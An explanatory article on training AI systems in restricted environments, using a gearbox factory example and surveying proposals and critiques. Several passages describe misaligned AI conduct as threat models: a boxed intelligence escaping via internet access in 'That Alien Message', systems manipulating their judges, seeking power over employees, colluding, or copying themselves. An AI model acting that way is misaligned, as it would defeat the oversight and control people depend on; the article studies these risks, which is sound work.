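# Training AI systems in restricted environments to limit what they learn and what they can affect

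## What it means to train an AI system in a restricted environment

Restricted training means training an AI system only on data and tasks from a chosen setting, such as a factory, a board game or a hospital's archive of X-rays, to limit what it learns. The usual aim is a narrow system, which is competent in only one domain (the tasks, objects and facts it is meant to deal with). Some researchers hope that such a system will also be safer, because it will know little about the rest of the world and have few ways to affect it. Others doubt that the limits can hold in any system worth building.

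An imaginary factory makes gearboxes. Its machines cut gears from steel blanks, harden them in furnaces, grind them and fit them into housings. A test bench at the end of the line then spins each gearbox and measures the noise. One AI system schedules and runs the whole process, choosing which batch goes to which machine, when to replace a worn cutter and how fast each spindle turns. Engineers trained it on the plant's sensor logs, images from cameras above the line, and a program that simulates the machines. They gave it no text from the internet, and the computer it runs on has no outside network connection.

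### Three separate limits

Three limits apply in this factory, and people often speak of them as one. They cover what the engineers train the system on, what it can act on while it learns (here, the simulator and not the real furnaces), and what it can reach after its restricted training ends. This later access includes information, tools, connections and further training.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make a related distinction between a system's knowledge and its affordances, meaning the extent of its possible actions. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind intact, who may be very intelligent but has no way to act on the world. An AI system can also have much of one and little of the other, and in the factory this can happen in several ways.

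Suppose the engineers find the simulator too crude and let the system learn on the real production line. All its data still come from the factory, and the computer still has no outside link. But learning by trial and error involves mistakes, which can now crack a spindle or ruin a furnace load of gears. Moving to the real line has removed the limit on what the system can affect while it learns, even though the limit on its data remains.

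Suppose instead that they keep the simulator but buy a general model, one that has learned from very broad data, such as much of the internet, and can do many tasks. They then train it for factory work inside the simulator. It cannot affect a real machine during this training, but it has already learned some chemistry, programming and contract law, and something about how people respond to a worried e-mail.

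Later access is easy to overlook because it can change years after training, and the people who change it may never have met the engineers. Suppose the purchasing department wants the system to order steel by itself, so a technician connects it to the suppliers' ordering pages. Nobody has retrained the system, so its knowledge is unchanged at that moment, but its output now moves money and lorries outside the building. Conversely, a firm may take a general model that learned with a live connection to the web and run it on a sealed computer in the plant. Isolating the model limits what it can reach but does not remove what it has learned.

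Developers routinely make changes of this sort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a *model* from the *system* that developers build around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. After release, developers often keep a system current by training it further and giving it access to databases of recent facts. For the factory, an inspection of the training data on the first day would therefore miss any data added later.

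### How a model comes to know things

The factory system, like most modern AI, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. Engineers train the network by showing it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them, rather than writing the rules of the task into it. What the model learns is spread across a great many weights, and there is no separate file of facts that an engineer could open and edit.

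Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. For a leading general model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, with billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With text, the model is trained mainly to predict how a passage continues. The factory engineers could do the same with sensor readings. They would start with random weights, give the network an hour of furnace temperatures and train it to predict the next minute. The furnace cools whenever someone opens its door. Until something inside the network corresponds to the door, its predictions will be wrong at those moments, and training will keep adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The model learns about the door, even though nobody labelled it in the data, because doing so improves the predictions.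 A general model picks up facts about people, law or chemistry from text in much the same way.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of developers further training a general-purpose model on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning works similarly to pretraining, except that the weights are not random at the start.

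In reinforcement learning the system learns by trial and reward. The factory system proposes a schedule, the simulator computes what would happen, and a scoring rule returns a number: one point, say, for every gearbox that passes the test bench and minus five for every one that goes to scrap. Training then makes the moves that led to high scores more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe the target as the expected sum of discounted future rewards, which one can write as

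r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. A system that learns this way can find a sequence of moves that appears in no log, because it learns from consequences and not only from examples. So anyone who wants to restrict it has to look at the world it practises in and at the scoring rule, as well as at the data.

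The phrase "we trained it on factory data" is ambiguous. If the engineers started from scratch, everything the system knows came from the logs, the images, the simulator and their own design choices. If they fine-tuned a general model, the same logs and images only adjusted weights that already held a great deal of other knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning has no step designed to remove that knowledge, so the restriction applies only to what the engineers added. Both systems might run the line equally well, so watching the line might not reveal which one was in use.

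Cost often determines whether developers adapt an existing model or train a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which developers can avoid paying by adapting an existing model. Training a small, narrow model from scratch costs far less, but its developers have to find or generate all of the training material.

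Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", falls between these two approaches. Bengio and colleagues list distilling a generalist model as one way to make a narrow system, along with training on a limited dataset for one task. A distilled factory system could have new weights and see only scheduling problems, but the answers it learned to copy would come from a model trained on internet data. Whether it counts as a product of factory data alone is therefore partly a matter of definition.

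### Four kinds of restriction

Developers have four main ways to restrict a system's training environment, and the gearbox factory uses three of them.

With domain-only data, the engineers start with nothing and add only what belongs to the domain, so they have to decide where the domain ends. Vibration readings clearly belong. Repair notes are harder to classify, because technicians explain faults in them better than any sensor could but also mention colleagues, suppliers and football. If the engineers include the notes, the system will learn from a small amount of human language.

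In data filtering, by contrast, developers start with a very broad collection and remove material on chosen subjects before or during training. The result is a general model that lacks withheld knowledge, meaning facts or skills the developers deliberately kept out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists examples with dangerous knowledge among the targets of this kind of curation, along with duplicates and material that raises privacy or copyright problems. Developers who filter must identify every subject they want removed, because anything they overlook stays in, whereas domain-only data leaves out anything they don't think to include.

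In a simulated world, the system's actions change only numbers in a program. A simulator of a factory, for example, tracks queues, tool wear and furnace temperatures. Each time the system acts, the simulator computes the factory's next state and returns it. The system therefore cannot break anything real, and it can practise only on what the programmers included. If they left out forklift drivers, the system gets no experience of them there.

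Games are easy to simulate. Bengio and colleagues observe that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, which let the Go program AlphaGo train on games generated from those rules. A gearbox factory is too complex to describe that way, so somebody has to write an approximate simulator or train one on the factory's logs. A system that searches hard for reward may then find what Bengio and colleagues call "false treasures", which exist only in the model of the world. An example could be a furnace cycle that scores well only because the simulator gets the cooling of steel slightly wrong.

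Physical or network isolation limits only what a system can affect. Engineers run the system on a computer without an outside link, perhaps in a locked room. Isolating a general model in this way would not change what it knows. Isolation closes some action channels but leaves others open. Action channels are routes by which a system's output changes something, such as a robot arm, a network link or advice to a person. The factory system must move machines to be useful, and it also displays messages that a shift leader reads and acts on. Bengio and colleagues point out that any AI system in a closed computer environment keeps some ability to act because it can interact with its human operators. They add that internet access significantly widens its possible influence.

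A "sandbox" is a simulated, software or physical enclosure meant to keep a system's actions from reaching anything outside it. Engineers use the word for both simulators and isolated computers. A "regulatory sandbox" is instead a supervised trial in which an authority lets a firm test a product under relaxed rules, and the product may well be a general model with full internet access.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

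A system trained under these limits can be described by its autonomy, generality and intelligence, the three properties used in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from an international AI safety meeting held that May. According to the Consensus, risk generally rises with each property, and systems high on all three are the hardest to control. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), the essay from which the Consensus took its diagram of these properties, defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks.

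Autonomy, generality and capability are matters of degree, and a system can have plenty of one and little of the others. *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of the essay Keep the Future Human, gives the examples of an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable; a small language model, which is general but weak and not autonomous; and AlphaGo, which is highly capable at one game.

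The factory system is designed to have low generality. It can run gearbox machinery, but engineers would have to retrain it to run a bakery, and that need for retraining is part of how Aguirre defines narrow AI. Its intelligence is high within the plant, assuming it schedules better than the human planners did. Its autonomy depends on how the plant uses it, not on its training data. With the same weights, it has high autonomy if it sends commands straight to the machines all night with nobody watching, and much less if a shift leader must approve every schedule.

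When the factory system runs unattended, it resembles a case that the Consensus discusses, a future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver. The Consensus rates the car's loss-of-control risk as negligible because its generality would be low, even though its autonomy and intelligence would be high. Loss of control here means that AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way of regaining it. Ordinary accidents are still possible, such as the car hitting a wall or the factory system destroying a furnace.

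The Consensus also proposes a way to limit each property: sandboxing for autonomy, machine unlearning for generality, and using systems no more capable than the task requires for intelligence. Machine unlearning tries to suppress chosen capabilities in a model that already has them. Restricted training also mostly limits generality, but it acts earlier, because it aims to keep the system from learning the unwanted knowledge at all. If the factory's engineers had started from a general model, the machines might run exactly as they do now, but the system would be much more general, and no one on the factory floor would be able to tell.

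## The case for restricting what a system learns

A system needs information about the outside world to plan how to affect it. To blackmail a shift leader, the gearbox factory's system would need to know that shift leaders exist, that people have secrets and that they fear exposure. Supporters of restricted training argue that a system without this information cannot form the plan, even if it is very good at scheduling furnaces. Engineers would also not need to read the network's weights to provide this protection, because they control what goes into training.

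### Separating learning ability from knowledge

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) developed this argument for a deliberately hard case, in which AI systems can already build systems more intelligent than themselves, nobody can tell what those systems contain, firms will use them anyway, and nobody has fully solved the problem of making them safe. He wanted a way to use such systems until that problem is solved.

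Drexler first distinguishes learning from competence. Infants know no grammar or vocabulary, but people call them intelligent because they can learn any language. Drexler likewise calls a system "superintelligent" if it has superhuman learning ability, regardless of what it knows. Such a system could know almost nothing at first, and engineers could then teach it only what one job requires.

The first of his three devices, distillation, produces the empty learner. (This is not the teacher-and-student kind of distillation.) He imagines an operation in which one AI system rewrites another to improve it, by whatever measure the engineers choose. Normally they would ask for a smarter system. Drexler has them ask for a smaller one:

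Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the least information needed to specify the system. The tasks test whether the new system can still learn a range of subjects from suitable lessons, so the operation discards everything it can without failing those tests. It keeps the ability to learn, which the tests require, but removes vocabulary, which takes up a lot of space and which a teacher can easily supply later.

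The distilled system could not recover the vocabulary by reasoning alone, since logic cannot reveal whether the people outside speak English or Chicomuceltec, a Mayan language. Drexler makes the same point about most of biology and chemistry, which depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. He expects the learner to keep some mathematics, logic and computer science, at least implicitly.

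Plans would disappear along with the facts. A plan to take over a particular power grid contains a great deal of information about that grid, and none of it helps a system pass a test of general learning. Drexler argues that distillation can remove a plan even if a hostile system has hidden it inside structures the learner needs, because it can replace those structures with new, compact ones that do the same job. Nobody has to understand a needlessly complex structure to discard it. This argument only works if the system doing the distilling is not itself hostile. Drexler assumes that the ability to improve AI systems arrives before dangerous agency does, or that developers can return to an early, harmless version and make the two arrive in that order.

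Once the engineers have an empty learner, they use the second device, knowledge metering, to control and record everything they teach it. They can make several copies and give each a different curriculum. One might learn to prove theorems, while another learns the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft and nothing about language or politics. After training, a second round of distillation can remove whatever the job does not need, including the ability to learn more.

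The third device deals with information contained in the work itself. The factory system would learn from a year of orders which customers are growing, when they run short of stock and perhaps which of them are at war. The engineers therefore save a copy of the system, called a checkpoint, before it starts work and load that copy for each new task, so it retains nothing it inferred from earlier orders. Resetting the system also makes its behaviour more consistent and easier to debug, but prevents it from improving with experience. Drexler therefore allows a looser version, in which the system forgets the task but a separate catalogue stores the technical result, such as a theorem or a circuit design.

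A narrow specialist solves only part of most problems, so Drexler would combine many specialists. In his engineering example, one specialist chats and exchanges sketches with the customer, another turns the conversation into a formal physical specification, and others generate and test designs that meet it. No single specialist both understands the customer's language and does the engineering.

Drexler does not claim that these techniques guarantee safety. Engineers can list what they taught a system, but they may find it extraordinarily hard to judge what it could infer from informal facts about the world. Combining specialized systems that are each safe could also produce a dangerous one. He adds that circuit design and strategic planning lie on a continuum, since both involve choosing means to an end, so a system that is very good at circuit design already does something like strategic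 planning.

The proposal was conventional in one respect. Drexler pointed out that machine learning already separated learning ability from knowledge, since a compact program could train on gigabytes of data to produce megabytes of opaque numbers. A developer who starts with random weights and a chosen dataset, rather than a general model, is metering knowledge in his sense.

### Leaving people out

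If developers can choose what a model learns, knowledge of human beings is an obvious thing to leave out. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a proposal called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a network, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Without a detailed picture of human behaviour, the model would be much less able to trick people.

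For the fuller argument, Hubinger refers to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, which recommends caution about any advanced system that models human preferences or behaviour. In their example, a city wants an AI system to design its mass transit. Its staff first try the system on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. The staff must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

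Kumar and Garrabrant think that people's approval of a design is stronger evidence that it is good when the AI system that produced it does not model people. The people judging a transport design can go only by whether it looks good to them. If the system knows about transport but nothing about its judges, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system could not have tailored it to them. But if the system has learned what people approve of, it may have produced a design that merely appeals to them. The more the design reflects the system's knowledge of its judges, the weaker the evidence their approval provides. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who has studied past exam papers, whose high mark is weaker evidence of understanding than the same mark from someone who studied the subject.

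Keeping information about people out of what the system learns reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When the staff reject a strange design, they adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when somebody inspects a result and changes the system, whereas a system that models its judges can optimise for their approval throughout its work.

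Kumar and Garrabrant also consider ordinary programming mistakes, such as a bug that reverses the sign of a system's goal. A system with an abstract puzzle-solving goal would probably become useless, but one that accurately represents what people value could start pursuing what they most want to avoid. Similarly, a system that predicts people well needs only a small change to manipulate them well. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that the very worst outcomes depend on information that a system without human models would lack, not that such a system would be harmless.

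Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a system from learning about people. A transit system is for people, so even stating the task of designing one conveys something about them, and a collection of puzzles carries information about whoever designed it. Many safety methods also rely on human feedback, such as ratings of a system's behaviour or judgments of debates between systems. A developer who excludes human models would have to replace that feedback with an automatic, independent measure. It is also unclear how anyone would turn a vague wish into a precise task without help from a system that understands people. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and should decide early. They note that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to acquire human models than one trained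 on human text and video.

Hubinger has reservations about both the safety and the usefulness of STEM AI. He thinks the best possible STEM solver would probably still have goals that conflict with human interests, since resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. The proposal relies on preventing such goals from forming in practice, which he hopes is easier when the model has no representation of people. But a model that reasons only about its sandbox could still build another model that reasons about the world outside it. For example, a STEM system asked for a better theorem prover might design a learning program with no such restriction. To prevent this, developers would have to stop the model from running any internal search for ways to achieve a goal, or ensure that each search ignores longer-term consequences. Hubinger is unsure which approach is right.

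He grants that a system confined to science could bring enormous benefits, such as cures for major illnesses. But it could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because that work requires thinking about humans and the system's safety comes from not thinking about them. Of the eleven proposals he compares, STEM AI is the only one with this defect. It could even make matters worse if the technology it produced made powerful AI easier to build but no safer.

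### Limiting actions as well as knowledge

Bengio and colleagues would restrict what a narrow system can do as well as what it knows. They describe agency, the capacity to pursue goals by acting, as having three "pillars": affordances (the actions a system can take), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others), and intelligence (which includes knowledge). They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

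Bengio and colleagues mainly propose a general system without goals, but they also consider systems with goals and narrow intelligence. A self-driving car has to prefer some outcomes to others, such as staying on the road. Its developers can train it on a limited dataset and restrict its actions to driving. They could similarly limit what a system that operates a drug-discovery robot learns and does. Since all three properties are matters of degree, Bengio and colleagues say only that the remaining risk might be small enough for safe operation. They also warn that narrow systems could collude. Drexler's engineers combine specialists on purpose, but these systems would combine on their own. In the factory, a scheduling system that knows machines and a purchasing system that knows suppliers might together do something that neither could do alone.

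As an extra safeguard, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy AI system without goals should check each action and block those likely to cause harm. They say that this guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. If it has to foresee long-term harm to people, it also needs to know a good deal about them. The factory would then contain broad knowledge, but in a separate system that only estimates probabilities. In STEM AI, by contrast, the hope is that no part of the system has this knowledge.

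### A region between useless and dangerous

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz tries to work out how narrow a system should be by identifying the abilities it needs and the ones it must lack. The post treats every ability as a separate dimension, so each AI system is a point in a space with very many dimensions. Some combinations of abilities would be enough to deliver much of what people hope to gain from superintelligence, and some would be enough to cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop. There may be a "Goldilocks zone" between these two thresholds, containing systems that are good enough at some things to be valuable but too weak at others to be dangerous. Mateusz calls the zone's usefulness a conjecture and lists its existence among the open questions. The post gives AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins,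 as an early example of a valuable system that will not cause a catastrophe on its own.

A bounded system's effects should stay within known limits, and people should be able to interrupt them before they become unacceptable. Mateusz asks about both properties inside and outside the domain. The limits should be stricter outside, because people usually control less of what happens there. When developers are unsure how large the effects could be, they need a more reliable way to stop them.

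One of the post's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them in glassware or on organoids (small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs). It needs to understand the literature, browse the web, turn what it reads into a chemical search, and design and run experiments. It must not be good at modelling human psychology or social dynamics, and it must not have the computing skills to copy itself elsewhere. The example fits the four cells roughly as follows:

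| | How large can the effects be? | Can people stop them in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | A reaction could damage equipment; the search favours drugs similar to ones already tested | A trusted person or a non-AI program checks every experiment before it runs |
| Outside the laboratory | A drug could have disastrous effects; the system lacks the skills to persuade people or copy itself | Extensive animal and human trials come before general use |

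The example also shows how hard it is to separate what a system needs to learn from what it can do without. Mateusz suggests that pretraining for drug research need not include politics or society. But this assistant searches the internet, which contains much more than papers on drugs, and it needs enough language to read those papers. Data filtering would have to keep knowledge of chemistry while leaving out knowledge of persuasion, and experiments can test how well it does this. In the post, Mateusz is optimistic partly because language models in early 2025 had uneven abilities. A model that could answer doctoral-level questions might still fail at noughts and crosses. Mateusz does not assume that this unevenness will last, and suggests that developers might have to create it deliberately.

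A second table in the post compares a system's capacity for benefit with its capacity for damage. Systems that can do little damage pose no catastrophic risk, and nobody would knowingly deploy one that can do great damage but little good. The danger comes from systems that can do both great good and great damage, because the expected benefits encourage people to overlook the risks. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the useful abilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones, and gives many examples, including medical research and self-driving cars. Developers also need to understand a domain well before they can bound a system within it. Mateusz therefore excludes the full automation of alignment research, though not every subtask. Hubinger's STEM system has a similar limit, for a different reason.

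### Knowledge, control and intelligence

These proposals restrict knowledge or actions and leave the system as intelligent as its developers can make it. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defends that ordering with a formula and a simulation. Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, writes a system's competence, meaning its ability to have large effects, as

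IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Control means the set of actions that the system can carry out. The first term covers discoveries that the system makes and acts on, the second covers existing recipes that it can follow without much intelligence, and the third covers raw power. A foolish ruler with an obedient army can do great harm through C alone.

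If intelligence (I) is 1, knowledge (K) is 0.5 and control (C) is 0.2, competence is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Halving intelligence reduces competence to 0.35, halving knowledge to 0.3, and halving control to 0.2. This order never reverses, whatever the starting values, because control appears in all three terms, knowledge in two and intelligence in one. Much of what Luuk concludes from the formula therefore follows from how it is constructed. Luuk presents it as a way of keeping the pathways distinct, not as a measured law.

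The independent support for restricting what a system learns is partly historical. Luuk argues that Archimedes was as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the experiments on light that prompted the theory. A superintelligent system with missing knowledge would face the same obstacle. It might think of hypotheses faster, but it would still have to wait for experiments to show which are true.

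Luuk applies this to "fast takeoff", in which a superintelligent system gains catastrophic power within minutes to a couple of weeks. For that to happen, the system must already have the critical knowledge or acquire it quickly, use it to gain control quickly, and then misuse that control. Restricting knowledge is meant to ensure that the system starts without the critical knowledge, while restricting control slows the step from knowing how to do something to being able to do it.

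The simulation represents research as a search through hypotheses. There are 100 real ones, each of which may or may not bring an improvement, and in most scenarios several times as many useless ones. Some become testable only after the agent has confirmed others, and every test takes a fixed amount of time. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would help, its chance of picking a helpful one is

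β + (1 − β)r

A "regular" agent has a β of 0.1 and a "superintelligent" one has 0.9. When half the hypotheses help, their chances are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent agent is only about 1.7 times as fast. When one in twenty helps, it is about 6 times as fast. As helpful hypotheses become very rare, the ratio approaches its upper limit of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each. In four of them, the agents begin with little knowledge. Two of those four also have gates, which are ten key hypotheses that take much longer to test because they need authorisation. Below are the average times, in the simulation's own units, that the agent takes to make every improvement it can find.

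| Scenario | Known at start | Useless to real hypotheses | Time per test | Gates | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | none added | 1 | no | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 to 1 | 1 | no | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 to 1 | 1 | no | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 10% | 9 to 1 | 1 | yes | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
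| Physical | 10% | 9 to 1 | 100 | no | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with gates | 10% | 9 to 1 | 100 | yes | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, mostly because the regular agent slows down. The superintelligent agent's time hardly changes between the first two scenarios. Slow experiments delay every agent. Even one that always chooses perfectly needs 902 units of time in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. In the digital scenario, approval gates slow the superintelligent agent by a factor of 4.9 and the regular agent by only 1.6. The superintelligent agent wastes little time on useless tests, so waiting for approval makes up more of its total time. It still finishes well ahead of the regular agent.

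The evidence for restricting knowledge is weaker. Luuk argues that agents with less initial knowledge take longer even when they are superintelligent. But in the digital scenario without gates, the superintelligent agent starts with 10 per cent of the knowledge and finishes in 10.5 units, sooner than in either scenario where it starts with 70 per cent. The other low-knowledge scenarios take longer, but they also have gates, slower tests or both. Luuk mentions a separate comparison that changed only the initial knowledge and found that agents with less knowledge searched for longer. He gives no figures for this comparison, and its agents also ended at different levels of achievement.

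In the digital scenario, replacing the superintelligent agent with a regular one causes a longer delay than adding gates does, so the results also don't show that limiting intelligence is less effective. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence substantially delays progress in every scenario, and instead argues for limiting knowledge and control on practical grounds. If a system improves itself very quickly, nobody can reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on knowledge and control also have time to work. Developers are also unlikely to accept less intelligent systems, and a system of modest intelligence can still do harm if it has a good recipe or too much authority.

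Luuk recommends that developers select training data carefully, limit which databases a system can consult, and give it only the permissions its work requires. He would also require independent approval or a physical key for dangerous actions. His definition of knowledge includes everything a system can look up with its initial permissions, so connecting the factory system to the web would undo the restriction even without retraining.

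Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration of the formula's consequences, not an empirical model of real AI systems. It leaves out competition between developers, discovery by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results in new combinations. It also keeps the time per test fixed, although a better instrument could speed up every later experiment. Luuk accepts that his measures could not stop a system that got past the controls and acted before anyone responded, which might happen in purely digital settings such as financial transfers or cloud computing. He also concedes that restricting control is ultimately futile, and only alignment remains, if every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority and a superintelligent agent will find it, though he doubts this is true.

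## The case that such limits fail in any system worth building

Luuk and the other supporters of restricted training assume that a system can know little about the world and still do valuable work. Critics accept this only for modest work. They argue that a system able to cure a disease or design a rocket would need much of the knowledge its developers tried to leave out, or could infer it. They add that if a system did lack that knowledge, other developers would build more useful systems without the limits.

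### Tasks that people define by their results

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, consider AI systems that could do science on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. They call such work a "hard task" and say it has four properties. Very few of the huge number of possible courses of action succeed. People can describe the task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps. The obstacles are new to the system, and they are so varied that overcoming them takes a wide range of skills.

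Nobody can list every obstacle in advance, so developers cannot give such a system a ready-made answer to each one. When the system meets an obstacle, it has to predict which actions will still lead to the outcome. To predict correctly, it needs true beliefs about whatever part of the world the obstacle comes from. In a later review of the post, Gillen says he now prefers to frame the argument in terms of the true beliefs that certain tasks require. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, likewise claims that a system needs information about the wider world to do well on real-world tasks.

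One of Gillen and Barnett's examples is the design of a fusion rocket. The designer has to deal with a steel producer, test its steel, and renegotiate or change suppliers if the steel is poor. A system that knew nothing about companies or contracts would get stuck here, even if all its engine calculations were correct.

Such limits work for a chess engine because chess, though hard for people to play well, is easy to specify. The board, the legal moves and the definition of checkmate cover everything the engine has to deal with, so it can beat any human player without modelling anything outside the game, such as how to distract its opponent. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) explains that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, can look ahead because it can calculate exactly what the board will look like after each move. Looking ahead in the real world is far harder.

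Isaac King, a reader quoted in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, argues that the real world, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, those of physics. The article expresses doubt that this makes real problems similar to chess. Even if King were right, that would not help anyone keep an AI that designs rockets ignorant of people. A simulation complete enough to include a steel supplier would also include the supplier's staff, and the AI could learn about them.

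Both sides can agree that a chess engine needs no knowledge of the world and that somebody on the rocket project must talk to the supplier. They disagree about whether people can divide the project into parts that resemble chess, each with known moves and a clear test of success, and do the rest themselves. Drexler's teams of specialists depend on such a division being possible. Gillen and Barnett argue that when a system removes one bottleneck in a varied task, the next one limits its speed. They consider research that goes 30 times as fast, with AI doing about 97 per cent of the work. If people still did a tenth of the project at their usual speed, it could go at most ten times as fast, however quick the specialists were.

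A developer might be very happy with a tenfold gain, or even a twofold one. Gillen and Barnett concede in a note that some economically useful tasks, such as writing relatively simple code, lack the properties of a hard task, and that AI systems can easily do them safely. Their argument therefore applies to systems that would dramatically speed up research, and it covers every system "worth building" only if nothing less ambitious qualifies.

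The gearbox factory system's task is much closer to playing chess than to designing the rocket. Its score depends on a real result, the number of gearboxes that pass the test bench, but the engineers can list its moves, and most of its obstacles recur. If a delivery of steel is too soft, the system can slow the cutters, or set the batch aside and alert the shift leader, who phones the supplier. If the owners told it to keep the plant profitable by whatever lawful means it could find, its task would become like the rocket designer's, and it would have to understand suppliers, customers and staff.

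Gillen and Barnett also use a factory as an example. They suggest that training an AI system to run one may reward it for gaining influence over employees, since influence helps it manage them, and that the system may come to value power over people for its own sake. The gearbox system has less opportunity to learn this because its simulator contains no employees. If the engineers trained it on the real line instead, it could earn reward by getting the shift leader to follow its schedules.

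An AI system that can do its job with a narrow model of the world can still cause harms that the model leaves out. A reply to the forum post *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach* describes a system that models only the warehouse where it is supposed to build a fusion reactor. If its goal is a machine that gives off electricity and helium, a battery and a leaking balloon would satisfy it. If it does build a reactor, it will ignore radiation that harms people outside, because its model includes nothing beyond the warehouse. The people who write the goal could add a radiation limit, but they would have to think of it first, so they must supply the knowledge that the system lacks.

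### Inferring the world from very little data

A very capable learner might infer what its developers left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues this in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story that puts humanity in the position of a boxed AI system. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of 256, one each second. People read each change as a bit, and after about a month and a half the bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell.

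After years of work, two theories survive. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and only the five-dimensional theory fits it. From further grids, physicists work out how the objects move and many of the laws of the senders' universe. Much later, people realise that the senders are not very bright and are trying to teach them the word "rock". They persuade the senders to give them internet access, break into computers and secretly build tiny machines. For the senders, all this takes about three days from their first attempts at conversation.

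Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer from it, but he thinks the limit is extremely high. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and forty could pick out one from about a trillion. A single photograph can contain millions of bits, although most of them partly repeat one another and so rule out much less. He even claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

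He makes the same point about limits in *AGI Ruin* and notes that AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But AlphaZero started with the complete rules and had to work out their consequences, while a system in a sealed factory would have to work out the rules of the world outside.

titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, disputes the claim about the apple. titotal, a computational physicist, grants that the first few frames convey a great deal. If the apple turns slightly, a good reasoner could infer that it is a solid object in three dimensions, and could soon infer that it falls with constant acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

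The film also cannot show why the apple falls. According to Newton, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of only a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes each apple billions of times as hard. On film the apples fall side by side without drawing together, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. The reasoner could prefer that idea only by assuming an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. An accelerating spaceship would explain the film more simply. Physicists ruled out such alternatives with purpose-built experiments. Henry Cavendish, for example, measured the attraction between two balls with a delicate balance inside a draught-proof enclosure.

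titotal then reveals that the post's own pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with code that contains neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. No amount of intelligence could find general relativity in them. The factory's simulator limits its system in the same way.

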